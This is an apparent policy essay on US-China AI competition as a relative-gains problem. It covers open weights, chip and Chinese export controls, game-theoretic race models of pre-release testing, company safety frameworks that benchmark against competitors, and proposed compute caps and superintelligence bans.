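Grieco's formula shows how such a gap could prevent an agreement. Suppose a ban would give each country protection from misuse worth 10, but China would lose 6 in business and influence and the United States only 1. China would gain 4 and the United States 9, so China would refuse if its sensitivity to the gap, k, were above 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Under a narrower ban, covering only models that had failed a test for biological danger, China might lose only 3. It would then gain 7 and, if the United States still gained 9, would refuse only if k were above 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5. These figures are invented, but a limit on only the most dangerous models has a better chance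 of being accepted than one on openness in general.

The Chinese case for openness is partly about safety. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), another commentary from the account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that Americans assume AI is safe only if a few companies control it. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for danger takes far fewer. If the weights are public, universities and governments worldwide can examine a model, reproduce its failures and build cheaper safety tools.

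This argument is sound but incomplete, because a flaw that outsiders discover remains in every copy already downloaded. China also has commercial reasons to favor open models. An open model runs on its users' computers, so a Chinese developer that cannot get enough advanced chips can still reach customers abroad. AsiaOne reports that low prices and improving abilities have helped Chinese models become more widely used in other countries since early 2025.

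American policy on open-weight models has changed with the competition. In 2024 the Commerce Department advised the government to monitor the risks of these models but not yet restrict them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly because they could become global standards. Those who want limits reply that rivals can use American models too. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama, an open model from Meta. They used a small, older version, which suggests that the gain was modest, but chip controls could not have prevented it.

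China may not always defend openness so firmly. According to a July 2026 Reuters report cited by AsiaOne, Chinese authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. A country benefits from everyone publishing while it is catching up, but has more to protect once it gets ahead. If Chinese models took the lead, Beijing might become more willing to limit open weights and Washington less willing.

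### American limits on chips

Export controls on AI chips come closest to a pure relative-gains measure. The US government blocks some sales that would make money for American companies, because China would gain more from them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The first broad controls followed the next month.

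The policy has since become less consistent. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that China may buy, though not the best Nvidia makes. Bessent said in November 2026 that this reflected Trump's "very firm line", according to Reuters.

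Records from the House Foreign Affairs Committee make the line look less firm. Its chairman, Brian Mast, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to release them on 19 November, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million they had sought, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, and Alibaba 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of working with the Chinese military, though the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers only after the Commerce Department had cleared their licences.

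The US approved the chip sales to China within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. In July Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was also holding them back. In August it began to admit limited numbers case by case, starting with ByteDance and Tencent, but most of the chips that each company had American permission to buy had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November Bessent still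 described a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips.

China thus turned away chips that would have helped its developers immediately, probably because a country that depends on a rival's chips gives the rival a way to coerce it. That is the danger described in Fearon's definition of a relative-gains problem. Some Americans favour the sales because they would create this dependence. They argue that Chinese companies that rely on Nvidia will buy less from domestic competitors such as Huawei, so selling a second-rate chip preserves the American lead better than selling nothing. American supporters and opponents of the sales therefore both want to preserve that lead, and neither policy looks like a safety measure to Beijing.

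The controls appear to have had some effect. AsiaOne credits them with helping keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead so far, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. The draft would add 40 technologies to a catalogue the government has kept since 2001, and 23 of them concern AI. China would ban exports of some and require a licence for others. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, although the public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

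Some of the controls aim to prevent misuse. China would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and vary it to escape detection, and would restrict AI tools for finding flaws in software. Criminals anywhere could use both, so other countries would benefit from these rules even if China adopted them for its own protection.

Other controls protect Chinese secrets or China's competitive position. The ban would also cover models trained on the most sensitive category of national data, and high-performing agents for defence or critical infrastructure. China would restrict models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, and designs for AI chips and the fast connections between them. It would also restrict agents that could, for example, coordinate at least 60 other agents at once or choose reliably among 200 software tools.

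The exemptions are wide, and at least for now China seems more interested in knowing what leaves the country than in stopping it. A foreign customer could still use a restricted Chinese model through a website or app, but a developer would need a licence to install it on a customer's servers abroad. The commerce ministry promised nearly automatic licences for releasing AI technology as open source and for Chinese companies that run their own data centres overseas. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

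The ministry said the controls were not aimed at any country. Yuyuan Tantian says American policy sorts buyers by nationality and political camp, while China's controls rely on measurable technical limits. The contrast is real but incomplete, because the ministry also promised extra help to members of the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organization. The commentary also says the system will let China cut off dangerous transfers precisely and gain more influence over international rules. These aims involve competition as well as security, much like the American aims it criticises.

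### A pact to protect the supply chain

A month later the United States and several partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to make AI supply chains more secure. The Financial Times counted nine signatories, according to *9 країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of its report. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which the count of nine leaves out.

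The signatories agreed to identify infrastructure that China could disrupt and to coordinate its protection. They also promised to guard AI technologies more closely where illegal transfers could give other states a military or intelligence advantage. This second concern is a relative-gains fear, expressed in nearly the same terms political scientists use. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, called security a shared responsibility because the knowledge, machines and ports behind a single chip may all be in different countries.

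Britain and Japan had signed the Paris Declaration a few days earlier, and InternetUA reports that the Netherlands, another Paris signatory, was preparing to join the San Francisco pact. These governments evidently see no contradiction between sharing safety work widely and keeping technology from China, but Beijing does. Science and Technology Daily wrote in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) that the United States and its partners were building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese government's science ministry, so its article is good evidence of the official message and weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe.

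### Does a lead make cooperation easier?

American supporters of export controls often argue that a lead is good for safety. A laboratory nine months ahead of its nearest competitor can spend three months testing a new model and still be six months ahead. If it is only two months ahead, the same testing puts it a month behind, so it will be tempted to test less.

A lead could also help in negotiations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies secure the supply chain, delay its adversaries' access to chips, and gain a clear military advantage. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its adversaries found it better to join than to compete. Yuyuan Tantian cites this plan as an example of dividing the world into camps.

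The delay of Mythos is the best recent evidence that a lead can help safety. If a Chinese developer had published the weights of an equally capable model in April, Anthropic's restrictions would have given defenders almost no extra time. Still, one company's two-month delay does not show that leaders generally use their advantage to be cautious. Bessent described the American lead as something the country's laboratories needed to keep, and if a government feels it must keep a lead, its laboratories cannot give up that lead to do extra testing.

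The argument also considers only the leader's side. A longer lead makes restraint easier for the United States, but it also means the United States could later do more to China. No one could enforce an American promise to use the time only for safety. In Powell's terms, a policy that widens the gap gives the weaker state more reason to worry about relative gains.

Critics add that the controls convince China that talk of safety is a cover for competition. Chinese statements fit this claim, as does the behaviour of the Chinese diplomats who came to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss chip controls. But Beijing has an interest in making the complaint whether or not it is sincere. One can also exaggerate how much chips matter to cooperation. When China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024, it cited American weapons sales to Taiwan.

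The events of autumn 2026 count against the strongest version of the critics' claim. China agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel in September, after four years of chip controls. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen a few days after the San Francisco pact. The Chinese commerce ministry, when it announced its own controls, also said it wanted to work with other countries against the risk of AI spreading or escaping control.

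But those agreements require little of either side, so they cannot show whether denial would prevent China from accepting something more demanding. A better test would be an agreement to keep AI tools for writing malicious code away from non-state groups. Both governments already want this, and it would not reduce the American lead in chips. If China refused even this agreement until Washington relaxed its chip controls, the critics would have much stronger evidence.

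## Testing and licensing models before release

Testing and licensing rules slow down a country's own developers, whereas export controls and security rules keep its AI away from others. A testing rule makes developers check what a model can do, and how well its safeguards work, before they release it. A licensing rule also makes them wait for the government's permission. Either could prevent an accident that would harm a rival too, but the rival could use the delay to catch up. The relative-gains fear that such a rule provokes depends largely on how much of its lead the country would lose.

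### A race between two states

Suppose two equally matched states are racing to build a powerful AI system. The first to build it gains 10 and the other gains nothing, unless the leader's system causes an accident. In that case, the leader gets no prize and each state loses 10. Testing cuts the chance of an accident from 20 to 5 per cent.

If both states test, each has a 50 per cent chance of leading and can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 4.25. If neither tests, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.

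Now suppose only one state tests, and the delay lowers its chance of taking the lead to 40 per cent. The chance of an accident is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 14 per cent, an average loss of 1.4 for each state. The tester gets 0.4 × 0.95 × 10 − 1.4 = 2.4, and its rival gets 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 1.4 = 3.4. The rival gets more than the tester, but it would get 4.25 if it tested too, and the tester would get only 2 if it stopped. Each state should therefore test whether or not the other does.

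The result changes if a state that tests while its rival does not has only a 20 per cent chance of leading. The chance of an accident is then 17 per cent, the tester gets 0.2 × 0.95 × 10 − 1.7 = 0.2, and its rival gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 − 1.7 = 4.7. A state now does better by skipping the tests whether its rival tests (4.7 against 4.25) or not (2 against 0.2). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states skip the tests and get 2, although both would get 4.25 if they tested.

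| Lone tester's chance of leading | Tester gets | Rival gets | A state's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4 | 3.4 | Test, whatever the rival does |
| 30% | 1.3 | 4.05 | Test only if the rival does |
| 20% | 0.2 | 4.7 | Skip the tests, whatever the rival does |

The best choice changes at about 36 and 27 per cent if each state cares only about its own gains. Grieco's formula also counts the gap between the two states' gains, weighted by k, a state's sensitivity to that gap. In the 40 per cent case, the lone tester then gets 2.4 − k and its rival gets 3.4 + k. A state will no longer test alone if k is above 0.4, and if k is above 0.85 it will skip the tests even when its rival is testing. A moderate fear of relative gains is therefore enough to create a prisoner's dilemma where none existed.

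A delay matters more when the race is close. Suppose that, without tests, one state could finish anywhere from 12 months ahead of the other to 12 months behind, with every gap equally likely. If only one state tests, a one-month delay lowers its chance of leading to 46 per cent, a three-month delay to 37.5 per cent and a six-month delay to 25 per cent. A state could accept a delay of about three months whatever its rival did, but a delay of more than about five and a half months would create a prisoner's dilemma. If the gap could be at most three months either way, even a one-month delay would lower the chance of leading to 33 per cent for a state that tested alone, and each state would test only if its rival did.

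### What published race models add

Economists and political scientists have built more general models of this trade-off between safety and performance. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, each competitor has capability x and chooses a safety level s. Its performance is x − s, and the best performer wins. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

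In that model even a tiny advantage in performance guarantees victory. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) allow for luck in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft of work published two years later. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the example above, a race is decisive if a state's chance of leading falls to 20 per cent, rather than only to 40, after a short round of testing. Enmity between the competitors also raises the danger, especially in decisive races.

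Emery and his co-authors also consider accidents caused by the loser's system. If such accidents are likely, each competitor is tempted to rely on the other's safety work. Suppose the accident risk in the example were the average of the two states' risks instead of the leader's alone. In the 40 per cent case, a state that skipped the tests while its rival tested would get 4.0 instead of 3.4, only slightly less than the 4.25 it would get by testing too.

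Knowing a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. States tend to compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners when they discover they are close. Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of everyone's capability was more dangerous than each competitor knowing only its own. Emery and colleagues found that this holds only when the race is highly decisive, and that public knowledge often makes everyone safer in less decisive races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment suggesting that a competitor that knows it is losing may become less careful.

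Information is more helpful when competitors can respond to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If a firm can hide its latest capabilities until it deploys them, restraint is harder to sustain, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The competitors in Emery's model choose only once, so they can't respond when a rival pulls ahead. The United States and China adjust their policies all the time, which somewhat strengthens the case for openness.

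Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high, neither firm would keep racing if it expected the other to do so. In between, the firms may or may not race, depending on what each expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-seeking firms but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Changing the harm from an accident has a similar effect in the simple example. When testing alone lowers a state's chance of leading to 20 per cent, both states skip the tests if the harm to each is below 13.75. Between 13.75 and 70, each tests only if the other does, and above 70 each tests regardless. Two governments that agree on every other fact could therefore disagree about testing because one takes the danger more seriously. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) looks for comparable thresholds in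 a model where each of two states either races or pauses.

### What safety work costs

None of these models uses a measurement of how much testing lowers a country's chance of leading, and no good one seems to exist. Outsiders can observe delay more easily than the other disadvantages of testing.

Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months in 2023 while they completed a security assessment, as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Later approvals came faster. Eleven companies reportedly had approval within a month of the new rules taking effect, and most leading Chinese models were approved within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Much of the original delay therefore probably came from setting up a new system.

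Developers also delay releases voluntarily. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Some of that work also made the model more useful, so safety alone delayed the release by less than six months.

The financial cost of testing is harder to assess because developers rarely publish what they spend on testing a model, and the same staff and computers often serve other purposes. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), describes safeguards as potentially costly and time-consuming but gives no figures. Compliance can be expensive in other industries. Abiri cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks bearing a disproportionate share.

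Testing leaves a model's abilities unchanged, but the results may lead the developer to add safeguards that weaken it. When OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on people's preferences, using RLHF, the additional training took about 2 per cent as much computing power as the original training. The new model did worse on some standard language tests, although mixing in some of the original training material recovered most of the loss. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a set of filters cut the success rate of attempts to bypass its model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent.

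These are small drawbacks for large gains in safety. But companies chose which results to publish, and the figures come from chatbots several model generations old. A few per cent more refusals might matter little to someone asking for a recipe but a great deal to an army using the same model to plan operations.

Safety work can also bring commercial benefits. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety may attract customers and skilled staff, and that a company with high standards is better prepared for future regulation. Nobody has measured these benefits well either, so even the net commercial cost of testing is uncertain.

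### What governments require

The United States, the European Union and China all want some oversight of powerful models, but they ask developers for different things.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main rule** | Executive order of June 2026 | AI Act, with powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Interim measures of 2023 |
| **What developers do** | May offer the government early access | Must evaluate the most powerful models and reduce serious risks | Must register public services and pass a security assessment |
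| **Time involved** | Up to 30 days | No fixed waiting period | About six months for ERNIE Bot, later often weeks |
| **Main concern** | Hacking ability | Serious risks of several kinds | Political content and security |

American officials worried openly about falling behind. President Trump withdrew an earlier version of his AI executive order amid concern that it could hinder American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. That draft had asked for 90 days of access, Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The trade publication PPC Land notes in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) that the final order closely resembled a mandatory Biden-era review that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office.

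*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of the models' hacking ability. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence.

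Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a release anyway by barring foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The reason for the ban is disputed. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, officials acted after reports that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic said that other available models could do the same things. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other explanations: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that it had a continuing quarrel with the Pentagon.

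On 26 June the US government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. The United States had kept one of its most capable models off the market for less than three weeks, and China had done nothing in return. This shows a government worried about a rival may still slow its own leading developer. But the order was aimed at foreign users, so it is weak evidence that Washington would accept a delay to protect other countries.

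The withdrawal may have hurt American suppliers' reputation more than the American lead. An industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American models if they thought Washington could switch them off. The EU lost access to Mythos within days of negotiating it.

Adam Conner, writing in Lawfare, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the government had not published the framework by mid-October, though CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials had finished it in August. The framework reportedly exempts lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026), which would spare American developers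 a delay in the part of the market where Chinese companies are strongest. Chinese officials who suspect that the United States does very little testing have no public rules to check, which makes it hard for them to judge how much it really does.

In September six American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that audits can reduce risk without removing the incentive to hurry. In an illustrative model with three racing laboratories, raising the share of computing power that each must devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 per cent. The figures are assumptions rather than forecasts, but they show that a safety rule can work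 as intended and still leave most of the danger in place.

The EU's rules do little to change the balance between American and Chinese companies, because the same obligations apply to every company that offers a model in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need a licence, but they must notify the Commission when a model is powerful enough to come under the strictest rules. The EU has few developers at the frontier, so it gives up less of a lead than the United States would by adopting the same rules. A developer that dislikes the rules can release its model elsewhere first.

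China's government dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules before they took effect, but kept security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". By March 2025, 346 services had registered. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, thinks the lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The rules cover services for the public, so they need not delay models for the armed forces. Much of the checking concerns political content and does little to protect other countries from accidents. The United States would have more reason to welcome China's testing if it concentrated on biological or cyber dangers.

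Rules that apply only at release reduce a country's strategic lead less than the example of the race suggests. While officials test a finished model, its developer can train the next one, and government agencies may already be using the current one. Chatham House observes that controls just before release do not slow the frontier of development. That should make the rules easier for a worried government to accept, but it also means they cannot prevent an accident inside a laboratory. They may also prolong the period when a rival cannot see what a developer has built, and Fudenberg and Koh expect this to make restraint harder.

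A short testing period with a fixed end is likely to raise only mild relative-gains fears. Each side can see when the other's models reach the market, and each has its own reasons to look for dangerous flaws. A licensing process with no deadline is riskier, because a developer cannot know how long it will wait and a rival may be able to exploit a long refusal.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

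AI companies face the same problem as states, and some address it in their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six companies had indicated that they might compare a model's risks with those of competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then ask the US government to regulate. OpenAI's policy allowed a similar change if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

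Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used looser wording. For example, Google DeepMind might adjust its security if its model were no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

Anthropic and OpenAI justify these clauses by arguing that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if a similar model lacks them. The argument is reasonable for weapons, because someone trying to build one needs only one model that will help. It is much weaker for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. Suppose a poorly protected chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms 5 in every million each year, while a better one has 500 million users and harms 1 in every million. Together they harm 550 people a year. If the larger chatbot were held only to the smaller one's standard, the total would rise to 2,550.

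A company would also have to know that its competitor's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. Developers struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without being sure that the model needed them. Competitors keep many of their safeguards secret, so a company could easily underestimate them and weaken its own by mistake.

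Small changes can also compound. If companies responded to one another ten times and each step raised the risk by 10 per cent, the final risk would be about 2.6 times the original. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the other developer would prevent it from leading such a decline, but it could still follow one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could let companies weaken their standards together.

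The clauses appear to cover foreign competitors too. A Chinese developer that published a powerful model with weak safeguards could therefore put Americans at risk both through the model itself and by giving American companies a reason to relax their protections. That alone gives Washington an interest in good Chinese testing, and Beijing has the same interest in American testing if Chinese developers follow similar reasoning. A company's promise to match others' standards can also support cooperation, as in the 30 per cent case of the race, where each state tests if it expects the other to do so. The existing clauses mostly describe how standards could fall, and they would do more for safety if they also committed companies to raise their standards when competitors did.

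### Does regulation lose the race?

Many American politicians and companies have argued that regulation would help China. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than impose European-style rules. David Sacks, a prominent Trump ally on AI policy, wrote in 2026 that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that some strategic analyses describe rigorous testing as an "alignment tax" that is too great a burden for the United States.

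Abiri calls this view the Regulation Sacrifice and finds a similar one in Beijing, where leaders describe AI as a contest for national strength. Each government is wary of binding international limits because they might restrain it more than its rival. Abiri argues that this relative-gains fear rests on three doubtful assumptions.

A country that gives up safety for speed may get only a few months' advantage rather than a lasting lead, because knowledge spreads through open models, published research and people who change jobs. Abiri points out that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular public ranking shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power.

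The ranking measures which answers users prefer, so it may miss differences in more dangerous abilities. A lead of a few months in hacking could still be valuable in a crisis. But if leads are generally short, leading is worth less. If the value of leading in the 20 per cent case is halved from 10 to 5, a state whose rival tests gets about 1.9 by testing and 1.5 by skipping. If its rival does not test, it loses 0.75 by testing and breaks even by skipping. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but each state still wants to know that the other will test. Abiri's point about short leads is therefore a better argument for both countries to test than for either to test alone.

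Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed up innovation, contrary to another assumption, that regulation slows it substantially. Abiri cites a British scheme that let financial firms try out new products under supervision and cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent. The median time for American drug reviews fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator more money and fixed deadlines.

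This evidence shows that good regulation slows developers less than bad regulation does, but not that it causes no delay. The British scheme was faster than ordinary authorisation, but not faster than having no rules. A 9.9-month review would be long enough to create a prisoner's dilemma in the 12-month race described earlier. Abiri uses ERNIE Bot's delay to show that China regulates its developers, which is a good answer to those who think only the United States would be slowed down. But the same case also shows that a new approval system can delay a company by half a year.

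Abiri rejects the remaining assumption, that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer even if it has few safeguards. Abiri argues that deregulation would leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near future, then to biological weapons made with AI help, and eventually to systems that nobody can control. A rival's restraint would not protect Americans from a dangerous model released in the United States. This is the strongest argument for testing, because a government would want protection from such a model even if it had no rival.

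A rule on public release need not delay the tools that a country's own defenders use, and the American framework includes early access for operators of critical infrastructure. Bessent argued for keeping the American lead on the grounds that only the leader will have the means to defend itself against other countries' AI. That is a much stronger objection to a rule that slows development itself than to a rule on public release.

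## Limits on training and computing power

Unlike rules on release, limits on training restrict what a developer can train, so they directly affect the lead that Bessent said American laboratories had to keep.

Some proposals call for a compute cap, which forbids any training run that uses more than a set number of calculations. Others call for a capability halt, which forbids systems that can do certain dangerous things, however little computing power went into them. Others would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A government cannot wait for such a system to appear before enforcing the ban, so in practice it also needs a compute cap or a capability halt.

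### A draft treaty

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a worldwide cap and talks on an agency to enforce it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and want to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join.

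The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Outside a monitored site, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach these limits. It also includes the thresholds in a recent American bill and in China's draft export controls. The times assume that each chip does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly what an H100 does at half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic.

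| Calculations | What happens at this level | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty requires monitoring | 7 days | 3 hours | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty bans training | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | American bill pauses development | 20 years | 4 months | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ | China's draft rules restrict exports | 198 years | 3 years | 12 days |

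The treaty's cap is low. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took about a third of the computing the cap allows, and training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the cap. People could keep using existing models, but no company could repeat R1's training.

Better training methods would gradually weaken a fixed cap. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run at the cap three years from now would match one that uses about 23 times as much computing today. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect.

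Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of secrets through inspections. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. They still prefer it to a race, which they think could end in human extinction.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would ban such systems permanently. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully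 staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

The bill also contains a capability halt, which would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research. The bill would therefore outlaw AI that leading American companies have already built, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine.

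The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the United States would pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. But the American ban and pause would take effect without other countries' agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake".

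The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Casar has since suggested a narrower law for the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract some Republicans. Lawmakers in Britain are also trying to ban superintelligence, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

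### Equal limits and unequal positions

An equal limit can favour either country, depending on what it limits. The United States has about five times China's share of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. If both countries froze the number of chips they owned, China could not close that gap.

A cap on each training run could hurt the leading state more than its rival. Suppose the United States would otherwise use 5 × 10²⁷ calculations to train its next model and China 10²⁷. If both accepted a cap of 10²⁷, the United States would lose its fivefold advantage, while China could train its model as planned.

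The United States could still run more copies of an equally good model. With five times as many chips, it could run five times as many copies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country's power will depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

The draft treaty caps training computing power far below what developers have already used, so American companies could keep their best models while Chinese companies could not legally train anything with as much computing power. Scher and colleagues describe their agreement as ceding the American lead, but a Chinese official could reasonably say that it preserves it.

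The table compares five limits. The entries are judgements, and they assume that both countries comply.

| Limit | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on each country's chips | Growth in computing power | The chance to catch up in computing power | Remains about five to one |
| Cap just above present training runs | The ability to outspend China on one model | Little at first | Narrows for new models |
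| Cap far below present training runs | Better successors to its best models | Its main way of matching those models | Largely frozen |
| Halt at a capability neither country has reached | The chance to get there first | The same chance, though it was less likely to succeed | Closes as China reaches the limit |
| American ban without a Chinese one | Its most advanced developers' work | Nothing | Probably reverses |

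China would find a cap just above present training runs easiest to accept, and the United States would find it hardest. A freeze on chips would reverse their preferences. In Fearon's terms, this could be an ordinary bargaining problem if the two countries could combine limits, perhaps by letting China acquire more chips in return for a low training cap.

### How a small lead might become decisive

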